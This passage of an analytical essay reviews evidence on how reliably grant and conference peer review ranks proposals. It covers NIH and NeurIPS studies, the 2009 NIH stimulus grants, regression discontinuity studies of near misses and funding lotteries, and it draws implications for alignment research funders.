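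This disagreement hardly matters to a funder deciding where to draw the line. Erosheva and colleagues defend reviewers' ability to sort a whole pool, but a marginal grant and a near miss are similar proposals, and both sides find that reviewers agree little about those. It is still unclear whether reviewers could do better at comparing similar proposals if asked to. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee point out in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* that NIH reviewers score each application against everything that could be submitted, so their scores are a poor test of whether they could rank the best ones. They suggest making that ranking a separate task.

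Panel discussion increases agreement within a panel, but not between panels. In the same project, *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had reached a shared view, and a different panel would have reached a different one. A funder that sees only its own panel's final scores could easily mistake this agreement for reliability.

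### Two committees for the same paper

The evidence closest to alignment research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%). One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). It covered 882 papers, and the conference then had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and again about half of the accepted papers would have been different under another committee.

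The committees' average scores for papers correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, about the same as average scores for grant applications, even though reviewers can check a paper's proofs and results but have to guess whether a proposal will produce any.

After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs, who oversee the reviews and recommend decisions, what the other committee had written about papers the two committees had disagreed on. The chairs responded about fewer than half of these papers. They said in 48% of the responses that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. More time for review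 would presumably catch more of these problems, since they aren't matters of taste.

The committees disagreed more when they were more selective. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on three, though they chose these partly for their interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than quality. If the conference had also accepted the rejected papers that chairs had marked as close calls, it would have taken 34% of submissions instead of 23%, and the other committee would have turned down 43% of the accepted papers instead of 51%. This pattern suggests that decisions are less consistent at alignment funders that accept fewer than one in ten applications.

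Newer evidence suggests little has changed. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from the ICLR conference to simulate second committees for papers submitted between 2017 and 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. The method somewhat underestimates disagreement when tested against the 2021 experiment, probably in part because ICLR publishes scores only after reviewers have seen and reacted to each other's.

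Reviewers also increasingly write with AI. Huang cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The share is likely higher now. AI could make reviews more thorough, but it could also make agreement a worse measure of reliability, because two reviewers who rely on the same model will tend to notice the same strengths and miss the same flaws. Cortes and Lawrence make the general point that reviewers can agree and still be wrong, using the example of two imaginary committees that would agree perfectly because both accept papers by counting their references.

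### Do better scores lead to better research?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so a second line of research compares their scores with what the grants produced. The largest study, by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015, annotated in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*), followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Each had a percentile score, from 0 for the best application a committee saw that year to 100 for the worst. Among grants from the same committee and year, a score about ten points worse went with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the top 0.1% most cited, after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution.

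Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations were randomly chosen, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

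Both results can hold because scores can predict average citations across many grants without reliably predicting which of two grants will get more. In the regression that Fang and colleagues report, each percentile point worse is associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants at the 5th percentile earn on average 96 more than those at the 15th. That is a third of the average for all the grants in the larger sample. But the citations of grants with similar scores have a standard deviation of about 600, so a difference of 96 is barely noticeable when you compare two individual grants. A funder would therefore gain a lot by following the scores across thousands of grants, but very little when choosing between two similar proposals.

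Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the slope of 9.6 may be too steep. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the funding line tightened, so newer grants may have had both better scores and more citations for unrelated reasons. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, and they still found that grants with better scores had more citations.

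Fang and colleagues go too far, however, when they call applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles indistinguishable. They tested whether the grants at each percentile differed significantly from every group with a worse score, including the next one. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile, the margin of error on a comparison between neighbours is larger than the expected difference of 9.6 citations. Differences between neighbouring percentiles can therefore be too small to detect even when the 3rd and 20th percentiles differ greatly.

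The two papers do agree that scores are most informative at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest. Li and Agha estimated that a grant near the 0th percentile would produce 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one near the 10th, which would double the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. If alignment research were similar, a funder whose bar was already well below the top could lower it further, and the newly funded grants would each produce only slightly fewer breakthroughs than its current marginal grants, which would already produce few.

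Both analyses cover only funded grants, so their results may not hold for rejected proposals. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with *more* citations. NIH staff had chosen to fund these applications despite their scores, presumably because they knew something in the applications' favour. Applications with similar scores that staff left unfunded would probably have done less well.

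The NeurIPS data seem at first to contradict the NIH data. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citations on a logarithmic scale. Among 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, it was 0.22, according to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021). Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. In the NIH data, Li and Agha found that scores helped identify the best research but not screen out the least cited.

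The makeup of each sample is part of the explanation. The NIH had already rejected its weakest applications, so few weak ones remained for the scores to identify. The choice of scale also matters, because the NIH scores did best at separating successful papers from extremely successful ones, and taking logarithms shrinks those differences. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* attributes the low correlation among accepted papers to range restriction, which is probably at least partly right. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation is 0.05, about two standard errors lower. As with the 25 NIH applications, range restriction explains much of the shortfall but not clearly all of it.

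### Clear differences and close calls

A funder can trust its ranking of two proposals more when their scores are further apart. If quality and noise follow bell curves, the chance that the higher-scoring proposal is truly better is as follows, with the gap between scores measured in standard deviations of the scores.

| Gap in scores | Reliability 0.25 (one reviewer) | Reliability 0.4 (two reviewers) | Reliability 0.6 (four or five reviewers) |
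|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 52% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 61% | 67% |
| 1 | 66% | 72% | 81% |
| 2 | 79% | 88% | 96% |

In a round with 800 applications, 60 grants and a review reliability of 0.6, the order of the 60th and 61st proposals is close to random. The 60th scores about 0.7 standard deviations above the 180th and is better 72% of the time. It is better than the 400th, in the middle of the pool, 89% of the time. A funder can therefore be fairly confident that its grants are better than its typical rejections, and confident that the first hundred near misses are worse on average than the funded work, but it has little idea which near misses are exceptions. Some funders therefore draw lots near the bar.

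Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones, but much of this gap arises because most proposals are rejected, not because reviewers recognise weak ones more reliably. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of cases for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% for the top-scoring ones. When most applications fall below the bar, two reviewers who guessed at random would also agree far more often about rejections. At NeurIPS in 2021, a second committee rejected 85% of the papers that the first had rejected, against 77% by chance, and accepted 49% of those that the first had accepted, against 23% by chance. Agreement therefore exceeded chance by more for acceptances than for rejections. In the expertise study, reviewers' scores were also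 further apart for the poorer applications, even though the reviewers agreed that those applications shouldn't be funded.

Mistakes near the bar matter because proposals with similar scores can have very different results. The median grant in Li and Agha's data led to 116 citations, but the average was 291 because a few grants led to far more. Any large funder's near misses probably include some outstanding projects. Reviewers can't tell which ones these are, so a donor has to average their value over the whole group, including the projects that will come to nothing.

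### Citations and alignment research

All the evidence that scores predict results uses citations, publications or patents, and the researchers who use these measures are wary of them. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to patients' health and survival. Cortes and Lawrence note that citations don't record whether companies or governments adopted an idea. Erosheva and colleagues cite objections that such measures don't capture novelty, rigour and potential.

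These problems are worse in alignment. Funders support this work to make future AI systems safer, and a paper's citation count is only loosely related to that goal. A method might matter a great deal if two or three AI companies used it in training, even if few academics wrote about it. A careful demonstration that a popular safety technique fails could prevent years of wasted effort but gather few citations, because people would stop working on the technique. Conversely, some techniques for controlling AI systems also make them more useful as products, and a paper may collect thousands of citations for that reason alone.

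Citations also depend on the size of the audience, so work on a problem popular with machine learning researchers will be cited more than equally good work on a neglected one. A funder may have chosen the neglected problem because nobody else was working on it. If alignment reviewers predicted citations poorly, they might be poor judges, or they might be looking for something else. A better test would be to have experts who hadn't seen the original scores judge, several years later, what each project had changed. Their judgements would be noisy too, so each project would need several experts, who would come from much the same small group that reviews the proposals.

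## What happened when science funders paid for borderline proposals?

Funders seldom learn what the applicants they narrowly rejected would have done with the money, but the NIH got a chance to find out in 2009. That February, Congress gave it $10.4 billion through an economic stimulus, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. The NIH had to spend this within two years, on top of its normal budget of $25 billion to $30 billion a year. It used $1.73 billion of the extra money to fund 4,497 applications that reviewers had scored well but that had fallen below the funding line. Almost all the applicants had applied to ordinary calls, without knowing that the extra money was coming.

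Two studies later compared these stimulus grants with ordinary ones and came to different conclusions. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) concluded that the NIH had funded the better projects first. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) found that the stimulus grants had received as many citations per dollar as the ordinary ones.

### Two studies of the same windfall

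Park and colleagues compared stimulus projects across the whole NIH with regular projects funded under the same call, so that both groups were working on the same kind of problem. On average, a stimulus project's most-cited paper had 9.9% fewer citations than a regular project's, or 13.8% fewer per dollar. Stimulus projects were not significantly more likely to publish nothing, but they were less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% of the sample. About 6% of regular projects produced one, and the rate for stimulus projects was 2.2 percentage points lower.

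Nearly all of the difference in citations came from R01s, the NIH's standard research grants. The gap in citations per dollar was about 20% for R01s and close to zero for smaller exploratory grants. Park and colleagues suggest that exploratory proposals may be harder to rank, or that the NIH may knowingly take chances on them.

Danthi and colleagues looked only at R01s funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), one of the NIH's 27 institutes and centres. They added up the citations of all the papers from each grant, adjusting for subject, article type and year of publication, and divided the sum by the grant's total funding.

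| | Park and colleagues | Danthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus grants | 2,790 | 165 |
| Regular grants | 9,866 | 458 |
| Outcome | Citations of the most-cited paper | Adjusted citations of all papers |
| Cost, stimulus and regular | $326,000 and $364,000 (mean) | $1.03 million and $1.87 million (median) |
| Stimulus grants' citations per dollar | 13.8% lower | About equal (median 2.15 and 2.03 per $1 million) |

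The costs probably explain much of the disagreement. R01s made up 62% of the regular projects in the larger study. If these had cost $1.87 million each, the average for all regular projects would have been more than $1.1 million, three times the figure in the table. Park and colleagues left out the records of continuation funding, so their costs look like first-year awards. That would flatter the regular grants, which ran for longer and went on to receive much more money. With the heart institute's costs, stimulus R01s would come out ahead per dollar even on Park and colleagues' measure. (A project's most-cited paper is also an odd thing to divide by its budget, since doubling the budget is unlikely to double the citations of the best paper.)

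The smaller study has a bias in the other direction. The typical stimulus grant lasted three years and the typical regular grant 4.9. Danthi and colleagues stopped counting papers in May 2014, when most of the stimulus grants had been over for less than two years and many of the regular ones were just finishing. So they counted nearly all of the regular grants' money but missed some of the papers it would eventually fund.

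Their sample is also small for such variable outcomes. Judging from the spread of the results, the true median for stimulus grants could be anywhere from about a quarter lower than for regular grants to a third higher. Gowder summarises an even smaller comparison, of 19 stimulus awards to small businesses with 479 regular ones. The regular awards did about as well or slightly better on most measures, but 19 stimulus awards are too few to settle much.

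The two main studies agree more closely on output per grant. In Park and colleagues' regressions, the best paper from a stimulus R01 had about 11% fewer citations than the best paper from a regular one. At the heart institute, stimulus grants produced 6.0 papers each, compared with 8.5 for regular grants, which is 29% fewer papers for 45% less money. I think the borderline projects were a little weaker but cheap enough to be about as good value.

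However, projects with equal value per dollar can differ in quality. The first million dollars of a project may well achieve more than the second, so the regular projects might also have looked more efficient if the NIH had given them smaller budgets.

Staff also chose among the near misses for stimulus grants, rather than simply funding the next applications on the list. NHLBI planned to fund R01 applications between the 15th and 25th percentiles if they could make significant advances in two years, and up to the 35th percentile for early-stage investigators. Across the NIH, staff seem to have favored people they knew, since projects with an experienced investigator were 4.5 percentage points more likely to have stimulus funding than regular funding, other things equal. A funder that funded applications strictly in ranked order might have had better or worse results.

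Even so, quality seems to have fallen only gradually below the funding line. In the invented heavy-tailed pool, with a review reliability of 0.4, proposals between the 15th and 25th percentiles would typically be worth about half as much as those in the top 15%. The stimulus projects showed no drop close to that size, at least in citations. They were, however, about a third less likely to produce a top paper. Budgets may explain part of this gap, because smaller grants that produce fewer papers have fewer chances at a top one. But a funder that cares mainly about rare breakthroughs should give this gap more weight than the averages.

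Park and colleagues found that the differences largely disappeared once they controlled for features such as the size of the research team, and suggested that the NIH might use these features to spot good projects. But they measured team size by counting the people named on the resulting papers. A project that goes well will produce more papers and therefore name more people, so this control removes some of the difference in success they were trying to explain.

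### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The stimulus studies measure what borderline projects produced with a grant, but they can't show how much of it the same researchers would have produced without one. Economists estimate this with *regression discontinuity*, which compares applicants who scored just above a cutoff with those who scored just below it.

Suppose a funder ranks 500 applicants and funds the top 100. Those ranked 91st to 100th should be about as able as those ranked 101st to 110th, especially since reviewers can hardly tell such proposals apart. If the first group publishes more over the next five years, the grant is the most likely reason. To test the comparison, researchers usually check whether the two groups had similar records before they applied.

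The calculation needs an extra step if some applicants below the line get funded anyway, or some above it don't:

effect of a grant = jump in output at the line ÷ jump in the share of applicants funded

If applicants just above the line publish 0.6 more papers than those just below, and the share funded jumps from 30% to 90%, the estimated effect is 0.6 ÷ 0.6, or one paper per grant. Economists call this a "fuzzy" design. It measures the effect only on applicants whose funding depended on which side of the line they fell.

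This method estimates the effect of a grant on a borderline applicant. It assumes that applicants just above and just below the funding line are equally good, so it can't show how borderline applicants compare with the funded group as a whole. It also doesn't measure the effect of funding applicants far below the line. A large effect at the line would suggest that the next few grants are worth making, but the effect could shrink quickly further down the ranking, or grow if weaker applicants have fewer other sources of money.

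Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied this method to NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. Each part of the NIH had its own budget and therefore its own cutoff, so they had dozens of cutoffs to study. Winning an R01, worth $1.7 million on average, led to only about one extra paper over the next five years. This was a 7% increase, since unsuccessful applicants typically published about 14 papers in five years.

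NIH postdoctoral fellowships also led to roughly one extra paper, but for these younger researchers that was an increase of about 20%. The fellowships cost far less than R01s, with stipends of $35,000 to $50,000 a year in 2003. They were also likely to be a young researcher's main or only funding, whereas an established scientist who missed out on an R01 could often continue with money from other sources.

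The R01 estimate probably understates the average benefit to applicants near the cutoff. Rejected applicants could revise their proposals and reapply, and 24% of those who missed the cutoff eventually won funding for the same project. The comparison can't capture the benefit to applicants who would have succeeded on a later attempt, and Jacob and Lefgren expect that these applicants had somewhat better projects than those whose revised applications failed again.

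### What happened to the people who just missed out

A grant can also affect whether somebody stays in research. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 to recent PhD graduates. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success, whether or not the winner is more talented. The programme suits regression discontinuity unusually well because every funded applicant scores higher than every rejected one.

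Over the next eight years, the lowest-ranked winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the highest-ranked losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But their publications and citations showed no jump at the funding cutoff. The early grant seems to have helped winners get later grants without measurably changing how much research they did.

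Part of the reason is that many of the losers gave up. Only 40% of the losers applied for the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and 10% of the losers won one, compared with 26% of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and their success rate per application had stayed the same, about 15% would have won. In this programme, the difference in applications therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and the rest comes from winners doing better when they applied. The winners may have had more time to write a good proposal, or the earlier award may have impressed reviewers.

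A larger replication by the Research on Research Institute found a larger role for how often researchers apply. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* summarises the work, which covered more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. Early winners again got more funding later, mainly because they applied more often and not because reviewers favoured them.

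*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares junior scientists whose R01 applications between 1990 and 2005 fell just below the NIH funding line ("near misses") with those whose applications fell just above it ("near winners"). Near misses who stayed in the NIH system published as many papers as near winners over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers.

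Attrition might explain the near-miss group's better results. A year after the decision, that group had 11.2% fewer active researchers than the near-win group. If the weaker researchers left, those who remained would look better on average even if rejection had taught them nothing.

Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing near winners who had published many papers but few hits, until both groups had lost the same share of people. This made the remaining near winners look as good as possible, but the near misses still outperformed them. They concluded that selection may explain some but not all of the advantage, and that failure may have made the survivors work harder or better.

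This answer is less conclusive than it sounds, because it equalises how many people leave each group but not which people leave. For example, two groups might each start with 100 researchers, 20 of whom will do outstanding work if they stay, funded or not. Among the near winners, 20 leave for reasons unrelated to their research, including four of the outstanding ones, so 16 of the remaining 80 are outstanding. Among the near misses, 30 leave, all of them people whose work was going badly, so 20 of the remaining 70 are outstanding. Removing ten weak near winners makes the groups the same size, but the near misses still include 20 outstanding researchers and the near winners only 16, even though rejection improved nobody's work.

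In its replication, RoRI also found that near misses who reapplied had more citations than near winners. It attributes the difference mainly to selection, since rejected people are more likely to apply again if their research has gone well in the meantime. It found little robust evidence across funders that rejection makes researchers better.

The output of the whole near-miss group matters more to a donor than why those who stayed in research did well. In Wang and colleagues' figures, the near misses had 11% fewer active researchers than the funded group, the same number of papers each and a 21% higher hit rate. By a rough calculation, they would have produced about 7% more hit papers per original applicant, even if everyone who left produced none. That difference is too small and uncertain to show that rejection helps, but it suggests that the R01s made little difference to how many hit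 papers these borderline applicants produced in total.

Many of the near misses who stayed soon found another grant, so we can't conclude that the research didn't need the money. Over the first five years they received only $0.27 million less from the NIH, although the grants they had missed averaged $1.3 million. There was no significant difference in the following five years.

### When somebody else would have paid

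A useful grant can appear to have almost no effect if rejected applicants find other funding. Jacob and Lefgren found that papers by rejected NIH applicants were just as likely to name at least one funding source as papers by successful applicants. The average paper named 2.45 sources, so a researcher who was denied an NIH grant might still rely on a co-author's money or a smaller funder.

A funder that counts every paper in its grantees' reports could overestimate its effect several times over. The heart institute's regular R01s each produced 8.5 papers in about five years, while Jacob and Lefgren estimated that an R01 added only about one. The comparison is loose because the samples are from different decades and a paper that credits a grant may have depended on it very little.

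In an invented example, a funder is considering ten near misses that cost $100,000 each. Each project produces 6 units of value if somebody funds it and 1 unit if nobody does, because the researcher still works on it in spare time. Funding therefore adds 5 units to each project, and ten funded projects produce 60 units.

Suppose instead that seven of the ten would find money elsewhere if this funder refused. Without its grants, those seven would still produce 42 units and the other three would produce 3, for a total of 45. The funder's $1 million would then add only 15 units, or 1.5 per grant, and a comparison of funded and rejected applicants would show only that gain.

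But the other funders now have $700,000 that they would otherwise have spent on those seven projects. If they spend it on seven more projects that each produce 4 units with funding and 1 without, the field gains another 21 units. If they save it, the field gains nothing more for now.

| Refused projects that would find other money | Value without this funder | Added by its ten grants | Added if other funders spend what they save |
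|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 45 | 15 | 36 |
| 2 of 10 | 20 | 40 | 46 |
| None | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The projects are equally good in every row, so a low measured effect could mean either that near misses are weak or that they are so good that several funders want them. Paying for a project that another funder would have funded lets that funder support something else if it is short of money, but achieves little if it already has more than it can spend.

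One way around the problem is to measure how extra money affects a whole area of research instead of individual applicants. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2015), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used quirks in the NIH's peer-review rules that gave some areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. They estimated that an extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents by private companies.

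This approach can detect benefits that a comparison of individual applicants misses, such as a company developing a drug from somebody else's research. It is also less distorted when one scientist's grant frees up money for another in the same area. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that additional NIH money merely replaces other funding, even though an individual R01 seems to do little for a borderline applicant. It does not establish whether 2.3 patents are worth $10 million, but Azoulay and colleagues give a range of estimates of the patents' private value.

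### From biomedicine to a small field

The stimulus expanded funding moderately. The heart institute moved its cutoff from the 15th to the 25th percentile, an increase of two-thirds. The same expansion would have taken AISI's Alignment Project from 60 grants to 100, almost exactly the number of proposals it shortlisted. So the stimulus is some evidence that the 41 rejected finalists were decent value, but it tells us very little about the 700 applicants below them. The stimulus also funded a mature field with thousands of established laboratories, where even good proposals often went unfunded. The NIH funded only about 17% of new applications at the time, and its reviewers had decades of results to learn from.

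Alignment proposals may also resemble the NIH's exploratory grants more than its R01s, which usually build on initial results. Park and colleagues found almost no difference in citations between regular and stimulus-funded exploratory grants. If alignment is similar, proposals that narrowly miss funding may not be much worse than the average grant, though we can't tell from the NIH data whether that would be because many proposals are good or because review is noisy.

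Rejected projects probably have a harder time finding other funding in alignment than in biomedicine, at least if they're large. A group that Coefficient Giving turns down for $1 million can't expect to get the money from the LTFF, since that would take a third of the LTFF's annual spending. In AISI's coalition, several funders consider the same applications in the same round, so a rejected group may have used up several of its options at once. Small projects have better chances elsewhere, and some researchers could take a job at an AI company, which might let them continue the same work or put them on something else.

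Alignment researchers have fewer other sources of funding than NIH applicants did, so each grant should make more difference than an R01 did. Individual researchers who live on small grants are more like the NIH's postdoctoral fellows, for whom funding raised output by about 20%, than like the heads of established laboratories. They may also be more likely to leave after a rejection, because they have less reason to wait for a programme that may not run again. NIH applicants could submit revised proposals at any of three deadlines a year, and a noticeable share of the junior scientists who narrowly missed funding still left.

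A funder could reduce this loss cheaply by telling applicants who narrowly missed out how close they came, as Bol and colleagues and the leader of RoRI's study both recommend. To learn how much difference its grants make, it could follow up with everyone near the funding line and ask the rejected applicants what other money they found and whether they went ahead with the project. A small fund would have too few applicants near any one line for a precise regression discontinuity, so it might need to pool several rounds or draw lots among a wider group.

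The NIH could spend its windfall quickly because it had kept the review scores of good applications it couldn't afford to fund. Staff still had to choose among them, but they didn't need to launch a new call or recruit thousands of reviewers. An alignment funder that expects a sudden increase in donations could do the same by keeping a ranked list of near misses and, when the money arrives, asking the applicants whether they still want it.

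## What can a funding lottery measure that an ordinary grant round cannot?

A funder with a ranked list of near misses will rarely get enough new money to fund them all. In 2009, NIH staff used their judgement to choose which near misses to fund with stimulus money, which is one reason those grants are hard to interpret. If they had chosen by lottery, the applicants who missed out would have been a fair comparison group for those who were funded.

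A funder can also draw lots in an ordinary round. Suppose it receives 100 equally expensive proposals and can afford 20. After reviewers score them as usual, the funder pays for the ten clearly best, rejects the 60 clearly weakest and draws ten winners from the remaining 30. This is a *partial lottery*. Many real schemes fund no proposals outright, so even the best must enter the draw.

Most supporters of these lotteries want fairer decisions and less wasted effort. But using the draw as an experiment could be worthwhile even if lotteries save no time and pick slightly worse projects.

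### Fairness and wasted effort

Fang and Casadevall, who also worked on the sceptical reanalysis of NIH scores, proposed a lottery for the NIH in *Research Funding* (2016). If the agency had money for a tenth of its applications, reviewers would choose the best 20% to 30%, and a computer would pick the winners from those at random. Applications that weren't picked could enter again four months later. They argued that reviewers can identify bad proposals but can't rank good ones, which leaves room for favouritism and prejudice in choosing among the best.

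*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2018) makes the argument about effort. In its model, researchers give up research time to write proposals, and they give up more when competition is stiff. In an invented example, review is perfectly accurate and there are ten grants. The eleventh-best project is worth 5 units, so its applicant would spend up to 5 units' worth of time to win, and each of the top ten has to spend that much to stay ahead. If the top ten projects average 6 units, science gains only 1 unit per grant.

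Now suppose the best 40 projects enter a draw for the same ten grants. The 41st project is worth 2 units, so a one-in-four chance of funding is worth only 0.5 units to its author, and each of the 40 entrants has to spend that much to get in. Together they spend 20 units, or 2 per grant. The funded projects now average only 4 units, but after subtracting what entrants spend, science gains 2 units per grant, twice as much as before.

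Real applicants don't seem to save time like this. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) surveyed people who had applied to a New Zealand lottery. Of the 126 who replied, 75% said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on the application, and 16% said they spent less. They still had to convince a panel before they could enter the draw. Lotteries may also attract more applicants, which could increase the total time spent on proposals.

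Drawing lots *before* review saves effort more reliably, but it turns away proposals that nobody has assessed. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that one such scheme cost 68% less than conventional single-stage review.

### Two comparisons

In the example with 30 entrants and ten grants, the draw produces ten winners and 20 losers who differ, on average, only in luck. Comparing the two groups shows how much difference the grants made. A draw measures this for everyone who entered, including applicants whose proposals were well below the funding line, while regression discontinuity measures it only for applicants right at the line. The comparison also accounts for counterfactual funding, since some of the losers will find money elsewhere.

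The funder can also compare the ten winners of the draw with the ten proposals it funded outright. All 20 received funding, so any difference in results comes from the projects, not the funding. This comparison shows how quickly quality falls below the top of the list, which an ordinary round can't show. A donor would want both comparisons, because near misses could be as good as the favourites and still not need the donor's money.

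### Results from lotteries so far

The Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which give NZ$150,000 to untested ideas that might transform a field. Three panel members read each six-page anonymous proposal and vote on whether it is potentially transformative and viable. Each proposal with at least two yes votes gets a random number from a spreadsheet, and the council funds proposals from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

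According to Liu and colleagues, the panels rejected 308 of 394 applications between 2013 and 2019, and 56 of the remaining 86 won funding. In 2016 and 2018 the council could afford every proposal that passed, so the draw created no comparison group in those years.

HERC, the Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford, describes the resulting study as the first randomised experiment on how medical research funding affects researchers' output. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). These intervals are too wide to be much help. Both include no effect, and the one for publications also includes the 7% gain that Jacob and Lefgren found for R01s and the 20% gain they found for fellowships. The council was still awarding Explorer Grants in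 August 2026, according to the University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026), so a larger study may become possible if the council still allocates them by lottery.

The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany compared proposals picked by a jury with proposals drawn by lottery. Its Experiment! programme offered up to €120,000 for risky projects and added the lottery in 2017. According to Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals from a shortlist of 80 to 120. The foundation then put all the proposals fit for funding into a drum, including the jury's picks, and drew the same number again.

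In both groups, 60% of the projects led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by the foundation's programme director, adds that patents and effects on careers were also very similar. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund near misses, but the groups were small. The programme made only 183 grants in total. Even if all of them had come from the lottery years and been split evenly between the two routes, the difference in publication rates would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Publication is also a low standard for a programme seeking breakthroughs.

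The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to settle close calls. Heyard and colleagues propose a statistical model that uses reviewers' scores to estimate each proposal's expected rank and a range of plausible ranks. If there is money for 20 proposals, one with an expected rank of 24 and a plausible range of 15 to 33 would enter the draw, while one with a range of 29 to 50 would be rejected. Limiting the draw to close calls wastes very little of the reviewers' information, but it may leave too few cases to learn from. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels used random selection for only 8 of 134 applications.

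The British Academy's lottery is much larger. Since 2022 it has awarded research grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences by drawing lots among all applications that pass a quality check. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that applications rose by about 70% and that the share of awards going to Asian or British Asian researchers rose from 11% to 17%. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) uses the academy's other schemes as a comparison and also finds a large increase, of about 500 applicants a year.

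The British Academy has extended its lottery trial to 2028, partly because it is too early to judge the research. The trial should eventually be far more informative than New Zealand's. In the 2025–26 round, the academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If about 60% of applications passed the quality check, as in earlier rounds, nearly 500 qualifying applicants received no award and could serve as the comparison group.

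Fang and Casadevall hoped that lotteries would also reveal how much good research goes unfunded, because anyone could see what share of the qualifying proposals won. But that share depends heavily on the threshold for qualifying. About a fifth of Explorer applications qualified, and two-thirds of those won funding. At the British Academy, three-fifths qualify and only a third of those win. The two funders were applying different tests, so these figures don't show that the humanities are shorter of money than New Zealand's medical researchers.

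### What a funder gives up by drawing lots

The most obvious objection to a lottery is that it ignores the reviewers' expertise. The heavy-tailed pool from earlier gives a rough idea of how much value that loses. Suppose review has a reliability of 0.4 and there is enough money for a tenth of the proposals.

| How the funder chooses | Average value per grant |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 11.4 |
| Top 5% outright, then lots among the next 10% | 10.9 |
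| Lots among the top 20% | 8.4 |
| Lots among the top 30% | 6.8 |

The narrow draw loses about 4% of the value, while the wide ones, which match Fang and Casadevall's proposal for the NIH, lose between 27% and 40%. Time saved on applications could offset some of this loss, but the New Zealand survey suggests it wouldn't offset much. Wang found that choosing rejected papers by average score beat a lottery, but that lottery drew from every rejected paper. A funder that first removes weak proposals would lose less.

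A wide draw can also reject an outstanding proposal while funding a mediocre one. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) criticises the most common design, which gives every proposal above a threshold an equal chance, for this reason. Funding reviewers' favourites outright and drawing lots only for the close calls avoids most of the problem, and several of the New Zealand applicants suggested doing this.

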